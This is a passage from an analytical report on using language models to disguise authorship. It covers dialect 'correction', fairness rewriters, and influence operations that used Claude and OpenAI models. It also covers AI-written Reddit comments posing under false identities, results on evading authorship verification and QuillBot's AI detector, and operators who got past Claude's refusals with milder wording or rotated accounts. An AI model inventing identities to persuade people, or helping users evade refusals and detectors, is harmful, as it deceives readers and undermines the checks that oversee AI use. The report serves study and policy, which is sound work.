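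|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6% | 0.54 | 65.6% | 0.35 |
| A4NT | 59.4% | 0.29 | 54.7% | 0.21 |
| Union | 73.2% | 0.51 | 65.4% | 0.36 |
| Intersection | 74.8% | 0.23 | 65.3% | 0.35 |
| Intersection, γ = 25 | 71.1% | 0.23 | 65.1% | 0.18 |
| Intersection, γ = 40 | 69.7% | 0.21 | 59.6% | 0.18 |

With γ = 25, intersection roughly halved the gap in both cases and reduced accuracy only slightly. A4NT also reduced the gap, but it damaged the text so much that the classifier became far less accurate. Without the penalty, intersection more than halved the gap at 95% imbalance but did nothing at 80%, which is hard to explain and suggests that individual figures in this table are not very stable. When the training data were balanced, the gap on the original posts was only 0.04, so a rewriter had almost nothing to correct. An organisation that controls its own training data could therefore fix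 much of this problem by balancing it, without rewriting anyone's posts.

### Whose English is neutral?

A rewriter that removes group markers often replaces them with the majority's English, which language models already tend to favor. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that after the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The paper also cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses their dialect. On this view, translating people's questions first, as Klisura and colleagues do, erases the dialect without reducing the prejudice against it.

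The paper proposes changing the model instead. The researchers measure the average difference between the model's internal states for the two dialects, then add a multiple of that difference to those states as the model runs. This moved models towards continuing in the writer's own dialect about twice as much as the best competing method did. It is a good remedy for unwanted correction, but a model could continue a dialect fluently and still rate people who speak it as less hireable.

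Union hardly changed the gap in the fairness test, although blending the groups' styles might seem fairer than targeting the majority's style. The objection is weaker when an author chooses to rewrite one text for one purpose, since many people already write differently in a job application than to their friends. It is much stronger when a school or platform automatically rewrites everyone's text. Authors who choose to rewrite can still lose some of their personal voice, and they aren't choosing entirely freely if they do it to avoid a penalty.

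### Who does the work, and who is left out?

Rewriting also makes the people who face discrimination responsible for avoiding it. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that some minority applicants already remove or reword memberships by hand, such as one in a society for Black engineers. Better software would make this easier but could also make it expected. If the employer rewrites every application instead, applicants have less to do, and nobody stands out for having used a tool. Applicants should then be able to check the result, because these systems have changed "wife" to "husband" and invented facts. Fixing the assessor's model would be fairer still, but people applying now can't wait for that.

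Many of the systems also assume that gender is binary. A rewriter that makes women sound like men has no obvious setting for a non-binary author, although non-binary people may need protection too. Kearney and colleagues found that Qwen3 was significantly less likely to advise non-binary users than men to seek medical attention. Language-model anonymizers are more flexible because an author can describe what to hide. Researchers still need test data from people with the relevant identities to find out whether this works.

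A tool that fails can be worse than no tool if someone takes a risk because they trust it. A job applicant whose dialect still shows after rewriting is roughly where she started, provided the text is still accurate. But a whistleblower who would have stayed silent without the tool could lose her job or her freedom if it fails. Developers can reduce this danger by telling users which attackers the tool does not stop.

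## How is the same rewriting abused, and can it be detected?

Hiding or changing the signs of an author's group can also help people deceive their readers. They can pose as members of a group they don't belong to, conceal that many accounts have one owner, or try to evade investigators or detectors. The evidence comes mostly from one university experiment and from *threat reports*, in which AI companies describe misuse of their own services. The people in these cases used general-purpose language models, not purpose-built rewriters such as A4NT or SEAL. Often the model wrote the text from scratch, so there was no author's style to hide.

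### Posing as a member of a group

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used 34 accounts to post comments written by language models there. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of these comments. One was supposedly by a male survivor of statutory rape, another began "as a Black man" and criticised Black Lives Matter, and a third mentioned a job at a domestic violence shelter.

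Models wrote these comments from scratch instead of disguising existing text. Jaidka and Ahmed explain in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) that the models generated 16 candidate replies to each post, another model picked the best, and that reply was posted after a random delay. For some comments, a further model first guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had started the discussion. The experimenters therefore inferred real people's attributes and replied to them using invented ones.

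Jaidka and Ahmed had Llama 3.3 70B label the 1,532 comments that Reddit later let the moderators release, and 42.9% were labeled as containing a first-person claim to some identity. That label covers jobs and experiences as well as race or gender ("I work in tech" would count), so the share that claimed a false demographic group is probably smaller. Personal experience served as an argument in 64.7% of the comments. Earlier studies found that most human counter-arguments on the forum claimed no authority, though those studies didn't compare comments from the same threads.

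Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the Zurich accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text, so their study doesn't show whether the false identities helped.

The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university called the risks minimal but formally warned the lead researcher. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Her objection seems stronger than the university's defence, because on a forum where personal experience counts as evidence, an invented survivor makes a real one harder to believe even if every comment is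 harmless.

Another case is closer to rewriting an attribute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who tried to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and checked the wording for errors in dialect and military vocabulary. Anthropic reports no successful recruitment.

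OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also describes accounts that used a model to invent US residents and Chinese immigrants, whose supposed comments encouraged an influencer to keep criticising the United States. Someone could instead run their own posts through a rewriter for months to pass as a member of another group in a debate. None of these reports documents such a case, and a successful one would be hard to notice.

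### Hiding that many accounts have one owner

Rewriting plays a larger part in networks of fake accounts. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake commenters on X promoted them. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote real journalists' stories, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. Prabhumoye and colleagues attempted this kind of slant transfer in 2018, and it is now in commercial use.

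The table shows four of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's report. Anthropic rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Six.

| Operation | What Claude did with the text | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| French agency, about 70 fake news sites | Rewrote real news with a chosen slant and wrote new articles | Two |
| Istanbul company, about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | Rewrote real news and removed the names of Russian and Chinese state outlets | Two |
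| Kenyan political marketer | Turned talking points and drafts into batches of 50 posts that seemed spontaneous | One |
| Russian operator of a radio newsroom in the Central African Republic | Turned talking points into scripts without the usual signs of AI writing | Four |

The radio operation reached by far the most people because it had a station. Most of the other content drew little or no genuine response, since disguising who wrote a text doesn't give it an audience.

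It didn't keep the French network hidden either. The articles varied in tone by region, but the sites shared one hosting arrangement, and most of the fake accounts were created in the same two months. On one day in September 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that operators usually combine language models with websites and social media accounts and seldom stay on one platform, which leaves a good deal of evidence outside the text.

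The greater fear is that one owner could give every account its own lasting style, so that nobody could link the accounts by their writing. No case in these reports shows this working, but the reports cover only operations that the companies caught, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable, so a network that hid its origin well would be missing. In Ma and colleagues' test, a system built to prevent such links still failed for 61% of authors once the attacker had 16 posts in each bundle.

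### Workers who conceal where they are from

North Korea places remote workers in foreign technology companies under false identities to earn money for the state. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found that these workers used Claude to get and keep jobs, and seemed unable to communicate professionally without it. CyberScoop's article on Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) also describes workers relying on AI after they are hired, to avoid detection. UNITED24 Media's *North Korea Is Using AI to Sneak Fake IT Workers* adds that the tools help them write emails and translate internal messages.

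Some of this is rewriting in the full sense, where a worker uses the model to put their own message into English that doesn't suggest where they learned the language. The experiment on academic abstracts suggests that this can work, because rewriting weakened the traces of authors' native languages.

Text is only one part of the disguise. Microsoft also lists VPNs, local accomplices, altered photos on stolen documents, and voice-changing software. The reports show that the workers used language models, but not that the writing alone deceived an employer who would otherwise have noticed.

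### Can a model impersonate a particular person?

Operators linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, went further than copying a group's style and impersonated a real activist. According to Anthropic, they had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts and then used it to hold political conversations with his contacts in his voice. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they weren't talking to him.

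People have long imitated someone else's writing by hand to deceive others. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise and emailed her family in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she liked semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists later saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she had.

*Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) retells the Starbuck case and tests whether a language model would do better. *Authorship verification* means deciding whether a particular person wrote a disputed text, by comparing it with texts that person is known to have written. The study used emails from the company Enron (76 authors), text messages (46) and tweets (60). In each collection, GPT-4o rewrote one person's text in the style of other authors, using samples of their writing.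 The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a process with several stages.

Six verification methods then judged the results. Three count features such as letter sequences and grammatical patterns, and three are neural networks. Zeng and Nini converted each method's score into a *log-likelihood ratio*:

LLR = log [ P(score | same author) / P(score | different authors) ]

A positive value supports the claim that the target wrote the text, and a negative value counts against it. With base-10 logarithms, a value of −1 means the score is ten times as probable if someone else wrote the text.

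The great majority of the values were negative, so the impersonation mostly failed. It failed most clearly on tweets and least clearly on emails. The values from one neural method, AdHominem, were close to zero and therefore inconclusive. Overall, the elaborate instructions worked no better than the single sentence.

Some methods even rejected GPT-4o's imitations more often than they rejected ordinary texts by the wrong person. On the emails, the rejection rate of a method called LUAR was 69% higher for imitations, partly because LUAR did badly on ordinary emails. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, LUAR must have rejected at most about 59% of the ordinary emails by someone else and wrongly accepted at least two in five.

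Zeng and Nini think the imitations failed partly because they were too varied. People reuse words and phrases, while GPT-4o's texts had a richer and less predictable vocabulary than the target authors' writing in all three collections. The neural methods may also have reacted to signs of machine writing in general rather than to the absence of the target's habits. In that case, a model that writes more like a person could evade them.

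Zeng and Nini tested a beginner's attack. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without training it on the target's writing, and used only one source text for each collection. They also asked a narrower question than an investigator would. Rejecting Debbie as the author of an email helps show that someone is posing as her, but it doesn't identify that person. An author who only wants to avoid recognition can therefore succeed even if the imitation is detected. The activist's contacts had no statistical software, and Zeng and Nini cite studies in which human readers often missed such imitations.

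### Getting past an AI-text detector

Many schools and publishers want to know whether a machine wrote a text. Disguising a text from detectors built for this purpose is easier, because it only has to resemble human writing in general. Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, tested QuillBot's commercial detector. They had Gemini rewrite 991 AI-generated answers to everyday questions, each in the style of one of 55 named authors, using a sample of that author's work as a guide. The detector scores each text from 0% to 100%, with higher scores for text it treats as AI-written.

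| Texts | Number | Mean score before | Mean score after | Rewrites scoring 0% | Rewrites scoring 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 991 | 67.9% | 11.2% | 66% | 8% |
| Originals scoring at least 50% | 699 | 95.1% | 12.0% | 65% | 10% |

The second row is the fairer test because the detector had already missed many of the originals, scoring 269 of them below 20%.

Scores varied widely by author. For ten authors, including the novelist Haruki Murakami, every rewrite scored 0%. For six others, the mean score was above 50%, and for the essayist Maria Popova it was 73.8%. Those six mostly write measured explanatory prose. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the detector may label such prose machine-made no matter who wrote it, but they didn't test this by scoring the authors' own writing. If they are right, the detector would wrongly flag the work of people who write this way.

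Copying explains some of the result. Rewrites with more than a fifth of their five-word sequences copied from the author's sample averaged a score of 1.5%, but those with very little copying still averaged only 15.2%.

The study doesn't establish how much of the text's meaning survived, because the typical rewrite grew from 92 words to 428 and nobody checked whether it still answered the question. The study also didn't include a comparison with a plain instruction to rewrite the answer, so the authors' styles may have contributed less than the rewriting itself. And it shows a machine's text passing as human, which is different from a person hiding their age or dialect. Still, it is good evidence that a low score from this detector doesn't mean a person wrote the text.

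Rewriting can also fool classifiers that identify which model wrote a text. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) got classifiers to attribute a summary to a model the researchers had chosen 60.8% of the time.

### What a detector can look for

The earliest rewriters were easy to detect because their output read badly. In *A Girl Has A Name* (2020), Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan used language models to measure how predictable each word of a text was in its context, then trained classifiers on these measurements. The classifiers recognised rewritten texts with an average F1 of 0.87. Programs that swap words, such as Mutant-X, tend to insert words that don't quite fit, which makes the text less smooth than ordinary writing.

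A modern language model leaves far fewer awkward words, but its rewrites have other regularities, such as the rich vocabulary that Zeng and Nini measured and the loss of contractions that van Nuenen found in three models. A detector can learn these too, but they are only evidence that a model helped with the text, which is now true of much honest writing.

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts. Their authors wrote 6,900 without help, used a model to polish 3,000 for innocent reasons, and used a model to rewrite the other 100 to deceive. A detector that flags 90% of the model-edited posts and 2% of the rest would flag 2,928 posts, of which 90, or about 3%, are deceptive. A perfect detector would flag all 3,100 edited posts, of which 100, still about 3%, are deceptive. The share stays low because detecting that a model edited a post doesn't distinguish deceptive rewriting from innocent polishing.

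None of the studies described here tested whether a detector can recognise the output of anonymizers such as SEAL or GRASP. Zeng and Nini studied imitation of individuals, and Ameen and colleagues studied AI-generated answers.

Evidence about accounts is more useful than evidence about prose. Shared hosting and timing linked the parts of the French network. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the radio operation after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company.

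### Deceivers and whistleblowers look the same

A detector that recognises rewritten text flags both a propagandist and an employee who has disguised a complaint about her employer. This can harm the employee, because her employer learns that the author had something to hide. Potthast and colleagues therefore required that nobody should suspect a disguise. If the detector also identifies the program she used, the employer can train a classifier on that program's output and recover part of the information the program removed.

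Widespread use of language models reduces this danger, because a flag on her note means little if most of her colleagues polish their emails with a model. Such widespread use also makes the detector nearly useless for catching propagandists.

The people who most want such a detector may be the ones writers need protection from. In the same report as the influence operations, Anthropic describes a surveillance platform that sorted social media users from Iran and the Gulf by demographic group, location and political leaning. It also describes Chinese security bodies that used Claude to track dissidents abroad. Either operation could easily use a tool that flags disguised writing.

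Since the text looks the same, a fair rule has to depend on how people use it. Running hundreds of accounts as if they were independent citizens is deceptive however the posts are worded, and a whistleblower has no need to do it. Posing as a member of a group is harder to judge. A woman who writes like a man on a gaming forum to avoid harassment also gives a false impression, but she doesn't ask anyone to believe an argument because a man made it. The Zurich comments, in contrast, used invented experience as evidence. Banning only invented credentials and experience offered as evidence would still allow her to write this way, unlike a ban on all false impressions.

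### Rules, disclosure and limits on tools

*Platform rules* did not prevent the Zurich experiment. The forum already banned AI-generated comments, and Reddit bans misleading impersonation. The researchers knowingly broke the forum's rule because they thought the question important enough. The rules helped only afterwards, when Reddit banned the accounts. 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that Reddit also threatened legal action and promised better detection of inauthentic content. Such rules punish deception only after someone uncovers it, and they will deter a university more than a foreign propaganda office.

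*Disclosure* means telling readers that a machine was involved. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI's usage policies already require this when people interact with an automated system. But deceivers have a strong incentive not to comply, and the Zurich team said that disclosure would have made its study impossible. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure isn't enough and call for independent audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible, for instance by claiming experience. Such audits could catch a model that invents a life story unprompted, but they would do less about an operator who asks for one.

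The scope of a disclosure rule matters as much as compliance with it. Requiring labels only on automated accounts places no burden on human authors, and is clearly better than requiring them on every text a model has edited. The broader rule would cover most polished writing, and would force a whistleblower either to break it or to reveal that she had disguised her writing.

*Limits on tools* can stop some abuse before anything goes online. AI companies see an operation while its operators are still preparing it, and Anthropic disrupted several before they had an audience. Claude also refused some requests, such as one to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Determined users found ways around the limits. The Malaysian operation's developers proposed milder wording after a refusal, and one producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

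A ban on impersonating a real private person in live conversation, as the MEK operators did, would affect honest users very little, whereas a general ban on rewriting text to change its style would block anonymizers along with the abuse.

Such limits apply only to models that a company runs. Anthropic could ban an engineer in Mali who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform, but the platform itself ran on local models and kept working. A rewriter on someone's own computer would also keep working after a ban. To find abuse, a company also has to inspect what its users write, which is why a careful whistleblower would choose a local model.
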